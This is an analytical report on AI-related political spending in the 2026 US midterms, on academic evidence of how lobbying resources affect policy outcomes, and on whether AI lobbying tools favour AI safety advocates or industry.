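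Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. In late October, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, put the network's most recently reported cash at $34 million. The group has said it is committed to more than one election cycle, so it could spend whatever remains on the 2028 cycle.

### Why the totals differ

White's tracker shows $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats, $6.7 million more than the $72.3 million in Transformer's tracker. Most of the difference is probably industry money missing from Transformer's tracker. In South Carolina's Senate race, for example, Transformer's tracker shows $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network for the Republican, Darline Graham, while press reports give $4.8 million.

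Two other figures support this reading. Hashim and Irwin, writing for Transformer, put Leading the Future at $28.4 million by October 16, more than the $27.9 million that Transformer's tracker showed for the whole industry side three weeks later. The tracker replaces old filings with amended ones, which might explain a small fall, but the network was still spending in those weeks. Citation Needed recorded $24.7 million of spending by July, and Stan cites a WIRED estimate of about $10 million for the general election, mostly in safe seats. Together these make $34.7 million, close to the $34.6 million reached by adding the missing $6.7 million to the tracker's total.

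If that is right, the pro-safety committees outspent industry by about 1.3 to one, not the 1.6 to one that the November 6 figures imply. The two trackers may also include different committees. Transformer's *About This Tracker* describes its list as a curated set of committees with known ties to the AI industry, so deciding which to include took judgment.

Other published totals measure different things. White's figure of $250 million combines AI super PACs with crypto ones. Sledge's $50.7 million covers only the two main networks in the primaries. Curi's $48 million for the safety side, from mid-October, includes both spending by groups and donations by individuals, some of them AI researchers.

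Committees filed another round of reports on December 3, covering October 15 to November 23. Political Wire's *Dark Money and Sly Tricks Were Everywhere* (2026) quotes the New York Times as saying that these reports revealed many late manoeuvres by outside groups, but not all of the donors behind them. The reports are likely to change the AI committees' donor lists and cash balances more than their spending totals, because Transformer's tracker already uses the 24-hour reports that committees must file on late spending. The estimate that they have just over $20 million left is therefore less certain than the $44.4 million spent.

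### Where the two camps overlap

Anthropic develops frontier models and is also the largest known donor to Public First Action. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave its $40 million on condition that the money not go to elections, so it should not be added to the $44.4 million of election spending. Such a condition has limited force, since a group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns when one donor pays for public education.

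On other issues Anthropic lobbies alongside its competitors. Tanglis and O'Grady list both Anthropic and OpenAI as members of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to approach the White House about data centres in 2025. They count a company's lobbyists on the corporate side whatever the company asks for. Anthropic's money therefore strengthens the safety side in elections and the corporate side in lobbying figures. Leading the Future's backers would argue that regulation entrenches established companies. If so, Anthropic would have a commercial interest in the regulation it supports.

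The pro-safety total also combines groups that want different things. Public First's network seeks binding rules through both parties. The populist committees think the problem is who controls AI. They want to make taking the industry's money a liability for politicians, and to make Democrats the party that opposes the industry. A politician could satisfy them by refusing industry donations and blocking data centres, without ever voting for a safety rule.

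The populists' share of the $44.4 million is uncertain. Subtracting everything Guardrails Alliance has raised and the $4 million Tomorrow Together announced leaves $28.7 million, which is close to the $27.9 million Transformer counted for industry and below the corrected figure of $34.6 million. This probably subtracts too much, because Guardrails Alliance is unlikely to have spent all its money on candidates, though Tomorrow Together may have spent more than $4 million. Still, the claim that safety advocates outspent industry depends on counting the populists as safety advocates.

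Some industry spending is also hard to classify. Leading the Future spent $200,000 supporting Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Hashim and Irwin saw this as a sign of how far the group had moved from its original purpose. It may also have been an attempt to stay on good terms with a likely winner.

### Ratios by channel

| Channel and measure | Industry or corporate side | Safety or non-corporate side | Ratio |
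|---|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying in 2025, pairings of lobbyist and client | 5,016 | 1,094 | 4.6 to 1 for corporate clients |
| Election money that the main groups said they had raised, April and June 2026 | over $140m | $80m | about 1.8 to 1 for industry |
| Election spending, Transformer's count | $27.9m | $44.4m | 1.6 to 1 for safety |
| Election spending, with the missing industry money added | $34.6m | $44.4m | 1.3 to 1 for safety |
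| The same, with the populist groups' money taken out | $34.6m | $28.7m | 1.2 to 1 for industry |
| The Bores primary | $8.1m | $15m | 1.9 to 1 for safety |

In the contest function with r = 1, the lobbying ratio would give safety advocates an 18% chance of winning, while Transformer's election figures would give them 61%. These results should not be averaged without an estimate of the relative value of election spending and lobbying, because super PAC spending helps decide who sits in Congress, while lobbying helps decide what goes into a bill. For a funder interested in a particular bill, the lobbying ratio is probably the better starting point. Five to one remains a fair working figure, though the true ratio is more likely to be higher than lower.

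Some of the technology industry's political money supports AI safety rules, but people often count all of it as opposition. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the midterms. That total is reasonable for a study of corporate influence, but it groups Anthropic with OpenAI as one industry. Using it to measure the opposition would put some of Public First's money on the wrong side, and moving $40 million from one side to the other changes the gap between them by $80 million.

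The more than $140 million that Leading the Future and its affiliated groups announced, as Axios reported in April, is money raised. It is more than three times the $44.4 million that pro-safety committees spent, but that ratio does not show how much industry outspent them. The $140 million also covers affiliates as well as super PACs, and one affiliate, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Adding up receipts committee by committee can count the same dollar twice. Leading the Future gave $10 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so that $20 million could be counted once when the parent committee received it and again when the arms did.

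## How much extra lobbying changes outcomes

Researchers have no accepted estimate of decisiveness, the exponent r, for lobbying, so r has to be worked out from studies of who wins policy disputes. The best-known of these studies found that the richer side wins only about half the time.

### A random sample of lobbying

For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) started from lobbyists' disclosure reports, whereas most accounts of lobbying start from a scandal or a famous bill. They picked organisations at random from the reports, with busier ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue they had worked on. The resulting 98 issues, from 1999 to 2002, ranged from trade with China to the rate paid to social workers in nursing homes. Sampling this way captured issues that never came to a vote, which studies of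 roll-call votes miss.

For each issue, they grouped everyone who wanted the same result into a side, whether or not its members worked together. They followed the issue across two Congresses, or about four years. A side scored 2 if it got everything it wanted, 1 if it got part and 0 if nothing. They measured its resources with an index of ten items, including lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership and the number of former officials lobbying for it.

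The correlation between a side's resources and its score was 0.08, too close to zero to be statistically significant. In the book's 2008 manuscript, the side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of 64 issues, and the side that gave more to campaigns got its way on 47%. The published book revised some of the manuscript's figures. According to *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner 2015), it gives 50% for the side that gave more to campaigns and 78% for the side with more high-level officials among its advocates, compared with 47% and 45% in the manuscript.

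Business did not dominate citizen groups either. It won nine of the 11 disputes in which it faced labour unions, but only nine of the 16 in which it faced citizen groups allied with unions or professional associations. LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) describes a study in which business lobbyists had less success than citizen groups across 112 disputed points in 70 European Commission proposals.

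The value of r implied by a 52% success rate depends on how much richer the richer side was, so the rate alone doesn't show that r is zero. If the richer side typically had twice the resources, 52% implies an r of about 0.12. If it had only a tenth more, an r of 1 would also predict 52%. Most opposing sides in the sample had roughly equal resources, because a well-funded push for change tended to bring out well-funded opponents.

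The lopsided issues are more informative, but there were only 19 of them. The side seeking change had far more resources on 12 issues, and change happened on five of those. Defenders of existing policy had far more on the other seven and won on six.

Baumgartner and colleagues also ran a statistical model that compared each side's resources with its opponents' and held other factors constant. For a side defending existing policy, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile of relative resources raised the chance of success after two years from 76% to 94%. For a side seeking change, the same move raised the chance of at least modest change from 17% to 32%. After four years, the effect was weaker for defenders and no longer statistically significant for challengers. These effects are smaller than critics of money in politics usually suggest.

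### Studies that find larger effects

Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode studied the Waxman-Markey climate bill of 2009–2010, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. They used a prediction market to estimate how much the bill would change each listed company's value, then matched the estimates to records of what each company spent on lobbying. According to UCSB, they concluded that lobbying cut the bill's chances from 55% to 42%. An earlier version of the study, summarised in EPIC's *Ashwin Rode*, estimated a drop of up to 12 percentage points and an average return on companies' lobbying of above 400%.

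Thirteen points is a large effect for one bill, and it is a net effect because companies lobbied on both sides. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, according to emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and both groups had diminishing returns.

A broader study, *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015), covered all federal energy legislation in the 2007–2008 Congress. According to Kang's slides, *Lobbying for Power*, lobbying changed a policy's chance of enactment by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, partly because competing interests cancelled each other out. The average return from lobbying was still over 130%.

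Lobbying can have a tiny effect on a bill's chances and still earn a high return, because a law can be worth far more than the lobbying costs. Suppose a company spends $1 million and raises the chance of a $5 billion gain by 0.05 percentage points. Its expected gain is $2.5 million, though nobody watching the bill would notice a difference. A safety group could make the same calculation with harm prevented in place of profit, and the result might justify the spending even if the bill remained unlikely to pass.

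Opposing lobbies cancelling each other out also explains much of the gap between the Waxman-Markey result and the random sample. A study that correlates resources with success measures only the effect that remains after opponents have responded. Lobbying can strongly affect each side's prospects even if the richer side wins only half the time. The symmetry argument relies on the same cancelling, though these lobbies matched each other's money and allies rather than software.

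Money may also affect outcomes by helping a side attract officials. Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials take the lead on an issue when they see that a side already has plenty of lobbying resources and other prominent officials. A single group's donations matter little to that decision. If so, some of the advantage credited to powerful allies comes from the coalition that attracted them. But officials also prefer to join sides they expect to win, so the 78% probably overstates how much recruiting an official would help.

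### The advantage of defending existing policy

Existing policy survived the first two years on 68 of the 98 issues, and all four years on 58. A bill has to get through committees, two chambers and the president, and its opponents need to stop it at only one of these stages. A bill can also fail without organised opposition, which the earlier model counts as a win for its third player, inertia. In 2000, phone companies and consumer groups campaigned to abolish a 3% federal tax on phone bills. Nobody organised against them, and the House passed their bill with two votes against. But the Senate had other priorities, the budget surplus disappeared, and the proposal failed in the next Congress.

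Among US advocates, 81% of those defending the status quo reported some success, compared with 41% of those seeking change, according to *You (Probably) Don’t Know How Pressure Politics Work*, Hillier's commentary on AI lobbying. Hillier credits the numbers to the political scientist Christine Mahoney but does not name the work. The most likely source is Mahoney's *Lobbying Success in the United States and the European Union* (2007), which drew on interviews with 149 advocates in Washington and Brussels about 47 issues.

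These figures are second-hand, and no one has yet confirmed them against the original. They count advocates rather than issues and include partial success, so both sides of a compromise can report success. They therefore don't measure a bill's chances of passing. The count of 98 issues is the better guide for the contest model.

Hillier gives other figures from Mahoney that are less encouraging for anyone lobbying on AI. US advocates got everything they wanted 60% of the time on niche issues but 7% of the time on issues affecting the whole system, and none did on issues with more than 50 news stories. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relation between an issue's prominence and whether policy changed. Both findings can be true, because a prominent bill can pass without giving anybody everything they asked for.

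The president mattered more than money. With other factors at typical values, existing policy had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29% chance when it was. The chance of change was 24% when the administration was not defending existing policy and 6% when it was. The administration took an active part in only about a third of the issues, but it is now active on AI.

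### Who defends the status quo on AI

Hillier argues that industry has the status quo on its side, because federal regulation is currently light and the White House will support keeping it that way until 2028. That is right about a new federal bill, though White House support now looks less certain. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026 a new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risk and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents.

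When industry seeks federal preemption, it is the side that needs Congress to act, because states have already passed AI laws. Safety advocates only need to block a bill. In 2025 the House put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into its budget bill, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) points out that the industry super PACs' midterm campaign for a single national framework came after that defeat.

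Safety advocates have been the challengers in the states, with these results:

| Bill | What it would do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety duties and legal liability for developers of the largest models | Passed by the legislature, vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Signed in September 2025 |
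| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and fines | Signed in December 2025 after the governor weakened it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026 |

Winning three of four is far better than challengers did in the sample, but these four bills are famous because they reached a governor's desk. A full count would also include the forgotten bills that died in committee. Democrats also controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so the bills faced fewer obstacles than they would in Congress.

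Some of the wins were partial. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and kept mainly the transparency provisions. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million in the version the legislature passed to $1 million. Partial wins fit the reading of the contest in which p is how far a law moves towards what the safety advocates want. SB 53 also fits the long time scale of the random sample, where lobbying on 62 of the 98 issues began before the two-year study period and continued after it. Policy had changed on 30 issues after two years and on 40 after four.

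Preemption is still unresolved. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which does not require a vote in Congress. But California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. Hashim and Irwin think that preempting state laws without an equivalent federal standard has become politically untenable. Safety advocates would still be unwise to count on the 99 to 1 vote, because existing policy in the random sample often changed when the president wanted it to.

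### The 2026 midterms

Gage lists the general-election results for AI-funded committees as of November 6, when a few races were still uncalled.

| Committee | Camp | Record in the general election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Industry | Lost all three competitive races it chose; won in safe seats and with Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Industry | All three of its Republican Senate candidates lost |
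| Public First network | Safety | Four Democrats won; four Republicans lost and one won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Populist | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Populist | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Gage warns that the effect of the populists' money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The populists' record of 11 out of 11 counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because he is on both lists. Nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

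Party explains most of the other results as well. Gage names 24 candidates whom these committees supported or opposed. Guessing that every Democrat won and every Republican lost gives the right answer for 22 of them. The exceptions are Pete Ricketts, a Republican who won in Nebraska with Public First's support, and Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who lost in Los Angeles. In the Florida race, Moskowitz, the industry's candidate, beat the Republican backed by Public First, which is on the safety side.

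The choice of races also distorts the committees' records. A committee that backs candidates in safe seats will win often without changing the outcomes, and one that targets weak incumbents will seem to have caused their defeat. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A better test would compare the results of Republicans these committees opposed with those of Republicans in similar districts where no AI money was spent.

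Scott Wiener's victory in San Francisco is harder to explain by party, since a Democrat was almost certain to win that seat. Public First had given another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. But Wiener was already a prominent state senator, and a single race isn't enough to tell how much difference the money made.

Even a clear electoral win may not change policy. Leading the Future spent heavily to defeat Alex Bores in the New York primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The midterms therefore provide almost no usable evidence about r for either side.

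### A range for decisiveness

The lobbying data allow a rough estimate of r, the exponent in the contest function. A side's odds (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) are proportional to the ratio of its effort to its opponents' effort, raised to the power r. Moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in the statistical model multiplied defenders' odds by about 4.9 and challengers' by about 2.3. If that move took a side from having a third of its opponents' resources to having three times their resources, a ninefold increase in the ratio, then r is about 0.7 for defenders and 0.4 for challengers.

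The ninefold swing is a guess, because the resource index adds up ten standardised measures and cannot be converted into dollars. A fourfold swing would raise the two values to about 1.2 and 0.6, and a 25-fold swing would lower them to 0.5 and 0.3. The 19 lopsided issues imply a value of about 0.45 if the richer side had five times its opponents' resources, but with so few cases, the data are also consistent with zero.

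A defensible range is 0.25 to 1, with 0.5 as the central value. Values above 1 would mean increasing returns on the first dollars a side spends, which is hard to reconcile with the diminishing returns Meng and Rode found. Values near zero are hard to reconcile with the 13-point effect in the same study. The literature review *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness* similarly concludes, with 60% confidence, that groups that out-lobby their opponents are slightly more likely to win. The range applies to lobbying on bills, and election spending may work differently.

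The running example also needs a status quo advantage. Change occurred on 30 of the 98 issues within two years and failed to occur on 68, so the odds of change between evenly matched sides were roughly 30 to 68. Applying that to safety advocates with 10 units of effort against 50 gives these chances of winning:

| Situation | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No status quo advantage | 40% | 31% | 17% |
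| Safety advocates propose a bill | 23% | 16% | 8% |
| Safety advocates defend state laws against preemption | 60% | 50% | 31% |

At the central value, which side is seeking change matters more than industry's fivefold advantage in resources. One more unit of safety budget also adds more when advocates are defending the status quo (about 1.25 percentage points) than when they are proposing a change (0.7), so a funder who cares equally about both fights should fund the defence first.

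If both sides automate equally, every figure in the table stays the same. If industry alone multiplied its output by five, the advocates' chance of winning at r = 0.5 would fall from 16% to 8% on a new bill, and from 50% to 31% when defending state laws. Without a status quo advantage, it would fall from 31% to 17%. That is a drop of just under half, compared with more than three quarters in the earlier calculation at r = 1.

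## Which side gains more from the same tools

Two coalitions can buy the same AI software and increase their lobbying output by different amounts, because their staff spend their time differently. The tools speed up reading and writing much more than they speed up winning a legislator's confidence. The symmetry argument's assumption that AI multiplies both sides' output by the same factor may therefore not hold. The difference between the two sides is hard to measure because most published figures on time saved come from companies that sell the tools.

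### What the tools do now

Basic bill tracking was cheap before language models. LegiScan, a legislative data service more than two decades old, lets individuals follow up to 50 bills in Congress and the states. AI products can cover far more bills and pick out the ones that matter to a client. The platform advertised in Gongwer's *The Lobbyist's AI Moment* (2026) also transcribes committee hearings and alerts users when their issues come up. In Bloomberg Government's *Lobbyists Flirt with AI While Remaining Cautious of its Promises*, Cristina Antelo, who runs the lobbying firm Ferox Strategies, said some of its junior staff use AI to monitor and transcribe congressional hearings.

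Bloomberg Government's *AI for Government Relations* promotes software that summarises bills and finds similar wording in different states. Both camps can use this because state AI laws borrow from one another. According to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, FiscalNote's PolicyNote helps draft legislation and policy reports and forecasts whether bills will pass. FiscalNote markets it to government agencies, but a lobby with an accurate forecast could avoid spending money on bills that would fail anyway.

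Gongwer claims that AI can cut the time needed to write a polished draft of testimony or an amendment from hours to minutes, with a person still shaping the argument and approving every word. If the House lawyers who complain about AI-drafted bills are right, some of the time saved may be lost later to fixing the drafts, often by someone other than the person who saved it.

The same platform helps users choose whom to approach by listing legislators' committee assignments, voting records and key staff. Gongwer also suggests using AI to adapt the same argument for a rural member who cares about economic development and an urban member who cares about fairness at work. Gongwer gives no figure for the time this saves.

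The software company Quorum says in *What High Performing Government Affairs Teams Look Like in 2026* that its software can assemble a brief for a meeting with a legislator in minutes, which used to take an afternoon. The brief covers the legislator's committee history, votes, recent statements and past dealings with the client. A sponsored article, Campaigns & Elections' *A New AI Tool Targets the Least-Loved Task in Public Affairs* (2026), promotes a tool for writing weekly client reports, which have grown longer as clients ask firms to cover more ground. Automated reporting probably helps a lobbying firm with dozens of clients more than a safety group with one cause, although donors want reports too.

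Savings over a whole week look much smaller. Bloomberg Government's *How Government Affairs Professionals Save Time While Staying Ahead* surveyed 105 satisfied clients, who said the company's platform saved them two to three hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows 5% to 8% more output. Satisfied clients probably overstate the benefit, and the figure covers the whole platform, not only its AI features. But the platform mainly helps people find information, so the survey is weak evidence about software that also writes testimony and briefs.

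Legal work, which involves similar reading and drafting, suggests a higher figure. Pearson Labs, a start-up listed by the early-stage investor Y Combinator (2026), claims to cut large law firms' cost of delivering corporate deals by 40% to 60%. If that is true, the same budget buys 1.7 to 2.5 times as much work. However, this is also a vendor's claim, and lobbying on a bill involves more persuasion of strangers than a company merger does.

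### Fed10

Three former lobbyists, Armand Iorgulescu, Zayan Islam and Winston Wei, founded Fed10, a firm built around these tools, in 2025 after leaving Harvard, Williams and Berkeley. As high school students in Nevada, they had pushed a bill through the state legislature that, by their account, affects about 344,000 people a year. They lost another bill because their paid consultants missed a last-minute committee change. According to YesPress, they started the company because of that loss.

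State legislatures and Congress introduce well over 100,000 bills in a busy year, and a bill that hasn't moved for weeks can be amended and voted out of committee within 48 hours. Large companies respond by paying lobbying firms retainers that can exceed $30,000 a month. Fed10 compares itself with a policy consultant who charges $500 an hour. For $30,000, a client would get 60 hours of that consultant's time. Fed10's agents are supposed to flag bills, draft amendments, and work out whom the client should call and what to say. Fed10 claims to have caught one bill that would have cost a client $10 million a year.

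The directory of Y Combinator, which backs Fed10, confirms only part of this. It describes a firm of AI agents that monitors every bill in the country, flags threats to a client's business and does a $500-an-hour consultant's work in seconds. It doesn't mention amendments or advice on whom to call. The entry also reads like the company's own description, so it is weak evidence even for the monitoring. It is hard to know whether the agents work well enough to save a client's bill. Fed10 had only three employees in May 2026 and five in July.

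AI lobbying firms have exaggerated before. LobbyMatic, run by Jacob Wohl, listed Pfizer, Microsoft, Palantir, Home Depot and Lockheed Martin as clients, but 404 Media's *AI Lobbying* reports that all five denied having worked with it.

Locke, a newer firm whose selling point is automation, still employs human lobbyists. Its agents analyse legislation and draft proposals for government contracts, and its lobbyists take the client from research to a first meeting. Its launch statement, in Y Combinator's *Locke*, reports revenue at an annual rate of more than $500,000 after six weeks. That is about $42,000 a month, less than two of the $30,000 retainers that large companies pay.

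Both start-ups target businesses, but safety advocates could use similar software. Industry may still gain more from monitoring all fifty states, because it mostly defends existing policy and a threat can come from any legislature. Safety advocates already know where their own bills are, so they would benefit most from fast warnings of amendments that weaken those bills. A bill tracker would not have helped them much with New York's RAISE Act, because the governor negotiated the changes that weakened it after the legislature had passed it.

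### From saved hours to a multiplier

Software that does an afternoon's work in minutes speeds up only the part of the week spent on that kind of work. The table shows how a small safety group and a corporate lobbying team might spend 100 hours. The hours and speed-ups are invented, but the speed-ups are roughly what vendors claim, adjusted for the time it takes to check drafts.

| Work | Speed-up from AI | Safety group's hours, before and after | Industry team's hours, before and after |
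|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and analysis | 10 times | 30 → 3 | 10 → 1 |
| Drafting | 3 times | 30 → 10 | 15 → 5 |
| Targeting and meeting preparation | 10 times | 10 → 1 | 10 → 1 |
| Reports to clients or donors | 5 times | 5 → 1 | 15 → 3 |
| Meetings and relationships | None | 25 → 25 | 50 → 50 |
| Total | | 100 → 40 | 100 → 60 |

The safety group now does 100 hours' work in 40 hours, a multiplier of 2.5, and the industry team does it in 60, a multiplier of 1.67. The same software gives the safety group a multiplier 1.5 times as large because desk work took up more of its time. With industry's budget five times as large, its advantage in effort falls from five to one to about 3.3 to one.

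That modestly improves the safety advocates' odds. At the central value of decisiveness, 0.5, their chance of passing a new bill rises from 16% to 19%, and their chance of defending state laws against preemption rises from 50% to 55%.

Even this gain depends on officials agreeing to more meetings. To produce 2.5 times as much of everything, the safety group has to spend 62.5 hours in meetings instead of 25. If officials won't give it more time, most of its extra briefs go unread. The industry team has the same problem, but it starts with more contacts and needs a smaller increase, from 50 hours to about 83.

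In a 2024 Quorum survey of 225 public affairs professionals, 35% named getting the attention of lawmakers and other decision makers as their biggest challenge, and 33% named lack of staff (summarised in ExpertClick, 2024). AI can make up for missing analysts, but it doesn't give legislators more time.

### Why industry might gain more

Money has usually bought lobbyists with better contacts and more experience, but even the best-paid lobbyist is one person, and a clever opponent on a nonprofit's salary can sometimes outwit them. AI may give the richer side a larger advantage, because a company can pay for a stronger model, let it work on a problem for longer, or run thousands of copies at once. So giving every citizen a faithful personal AI would not make citizens the equals of corporations. In a lawsuit or a negotiation, a cheap personal model would probably lose to an expensive corporate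 one, just as a person with an ordinary lawyer tends to lose to a company with a better legal team.

Corporations may also coordinate their AIs better. One company can have all its agents share information and follow a single strategy, whereas a million personal assistants serve people with different aims. Some advice is also useful only to those who can afford to follow it. The same model might advise two coalitions to buy $5 million of advertising to save a bill, when only one of them has the money.

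This reasoning fits individual citizens better than professional lobbies. Safety advocates have organisations that can pool their budgets and share one set of tools, while AI companies have rival products and different legal concerns. Volunteers who write to their representatives on their own are closer to the citizens with personal assistants. The size of the disadvantage is also uncertain, because researchers know little about how AIs of unequal strength fare when they bargain with each other.

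A stronger model would add little to much of the work. Once a model can read a bill and correctly identify whom it affects, extra computing power doesn't make the answer more correct. Even if software did all of the industry team's desk work instantly, the team would still need 50 hours for meetings, and its multiplier would be 2, below the safety group's 2.5 with ordinary tools. A stronger model would help industry more by doing things that ordinary models do badly, such as finding an amendment that a divided committee will accept.

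AI developers can use their own models before they release them. Each model gives them only a temporary advantage, but a new model soon follows, so a developer could stay a few months ahead of its customers indefinitely. A one-model lead can matter a great deal when a task is at the edge of what models can do, as it was in Nay's experiment, but it matters much less once the older model does the task well.

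Most industry opponents don't have access to unreleased models. Venture capital firms and trade groups buy released ones, unless a developer in their coalition shares something better. If Anthropic shared its unreleased models with the safety groups it supports, those groups could have better tools than many of their opponents.

Money also pays for people who adapt the tools to the work. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, who is, among other roles, chief AI officer at the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy. A team of five is unlikely to have a chief AI officer. Subscription software reduces the need for such staff, but someone still has to connect it to the group's files and check its output.

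Industry's records of past lobbying contacts may be its most durable advantage. Quorum's meeting software combines public legislative data with the client's own record of past contacts. The public data are the same for everyone, but an organisation that has logged ten years of meetings gets a much better brief than one founded last year. A new safety group can't buy the US Chamber of Commerce's notes on which arguments each staffer distrusts, but it can start keeping its own, which would also preserve knowledge when an experienced employee leaves.

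### Why safety advocates might gain more

A large lobbying operation usually has someone to read an important bill, so software that reads it saves money or frees that person for other work. A small group may have no one, and without the software it would miss the bill or ask for changes too late. Each additional analysis is usually worth less than the one before, so the same software can add more to the smaller side's influence even if it saves both sides the same number of hours.

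The 2024 Quorum survey fits this account, since staff shortages seemed to affect nonprofits most. Paul Miller, who runs a small lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that AI might help firms like his analyse legislation faster and perhaps compete with bigger ones. He also said he would resist using it to write proposed legislation. That reluctance seems to have become less common now that congressional staff and outside groups draft bills with chatbots.

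Safety groups may also have benefited because large firms were slow to adopt the tools. In Law360's *Firms Taking Cautious Approach To AI-Assisted Lobbying*, Guillermo Christensen, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, described them as "very, very slow and cautious". They worried about inaccurate information and about putting clients' privileged material on an outside company's system. Safety groups work mostly with public bills and published research, so they have fewer secrets to protect. But the article's interviews date from the early months of ChatGPT. Large clients have since had time to negotiate secure versions of the software, and AI developers never needed an outside company's system.

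Adoption figures suggest that little of this head start remains. In the 2024 survey, 64% of public affairs professionals were not using AI at work, according to Quorum's *Resource constraints, impending election pressures compound advocacy complexity*. Two years later, Agility PR's *2026 Media Habits Report* reported that 96% of Washington policy insiders use AI daily. The surveys asked different groups, and daily use can mean anything from one search to a team of agents, so the rise may be smaller than it looks. Still, hardly anyone in Washington can now gain an edge just by having the tools.

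Teams still vary in how well they use the tools. Quorum's *Beyond the Hype* (2026) describes public affairs teams as experimenting, with no agreed method. A small group can change how it works in a week, while a law firm with hundreds of lobbyists must consult committees first. Safety groups may also find it easier to recruit people who understand the models, since AI researchers already donate to their cause. Neither advantage is likely to last once other teams copy good methods.

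There is little direct evidence that safety groups have benefited. FiscalNote's *The 2026 State of Government Affairs Report* (2026) surveyed 181 professionals from a broad range of industries. A sample of that size can include only a few AI safety advocates, so it could not show whether groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign for strict limits on advanced AI, use the tools more or less than their opponents. The case that they gain more therefore relies on how small nonprofits work in general. Funders could test it cheaply by asking grantees how they spent their time before and after adopting AI, and what they did with the hours they saved.

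### How far apart the multipliers could be

The evidence doesn't show which side has the larger multiplier, but it suggests that the difference is modest, because both sides can buy much the same software and both spend many hours on work that the software can't do. A reasonable guess is that the safety advocates' multiplier is between 0.7 and 1.5 times industry's. The upper end comes from the invented timetable, and the lower end reflects a similar advantage for industry from better models and private records.

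| Safety advocates' multiplier compared with industry's | Chance of passing a new bill | Chance of defending state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 times | 14% | 46% |
| Equal | 16% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 19% | 55% |

These figures assume a decisiveness of 0.5 and an industry budget five times the safety advocates'. Across the whole range, the tools change the chance of passing a bill less than the choice between proposing a law and defending one. If the Bloomberg Government survey is closer to the truth, the range is too wide. If one side gained 5% and the other 8%, neither chance would change by a full percentage point.

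A safety group that barely uses AI could fall well outside this range. If its own multiplier were 1 and industry's were 2.5, its chance of passing a new bill would drop to 11%. Such a group would gain more from learning to use ordinary tools properly than from worrying about a developer's secret ones.

### Buying tools from an opponent

Some safety advocates may dislike paying OpenAI for help in regulating it, especially since its president helps fund Leading the Future. But their payments would add very little to the industry's lobbying budget. Suppose a group with a budget of 10 units spends 2% of it on an opponent's software, and the opponent puts 1% of that revenue into lobbying. If the industry's lobbying budget was 50 units, it would rise to 50.002.

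Depending on an AI company's model carries other risks. A group that types its strategy into a chatbot trusts the provider not to read it. An AI company caught reading customers' files for political advantage would lose far more in business than it could gain on one bill, so this seems unlikely, but a group can still keep its most sensitive plans out of the system. Bias in the model's answers would be harder to notice. If those answers slightly favoured the company's position on liability, a brief written with the model's help might contain concessions before negotiations began. Having another company's model criticise the draft would catch some of this bias.

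Usage policies could matter more than either risk, because a provider can forbid customers to use its models for lobbying. A ban that every provider enforced equally would push both sides' multipliers back towards 1. In practice, a ban would fall hardest on lobbies that depend on outside providers and follow the rules. A developer's terms of service bind its customers, so the developer could keep using its own models to lobby on its own behalf. Safety groups should therefore check a provider's current terms before building their work around its product, and make sure they could switch to another.

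Safety advocates can use Anthropic's Claude models, which did best in a benchmark of political persuasion. Anthropic also supports some of the same rules they do. Advocates can instead run an openly available model on their own computers, which keeps their plans private, though the model may be weaker.

Schneier and Sanders object to the arms race more broadly in Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, arguing that any edge one side gains from AI will probably be temporary, while the companies that sell the technology profit whichever side is ahead ("the house always wins"). In most of their examples, such as courts and academic journals, these companies have no stake in the individual dispute, but in a fight over AI regulation, some of them are also lobbying for one of the outcomes.

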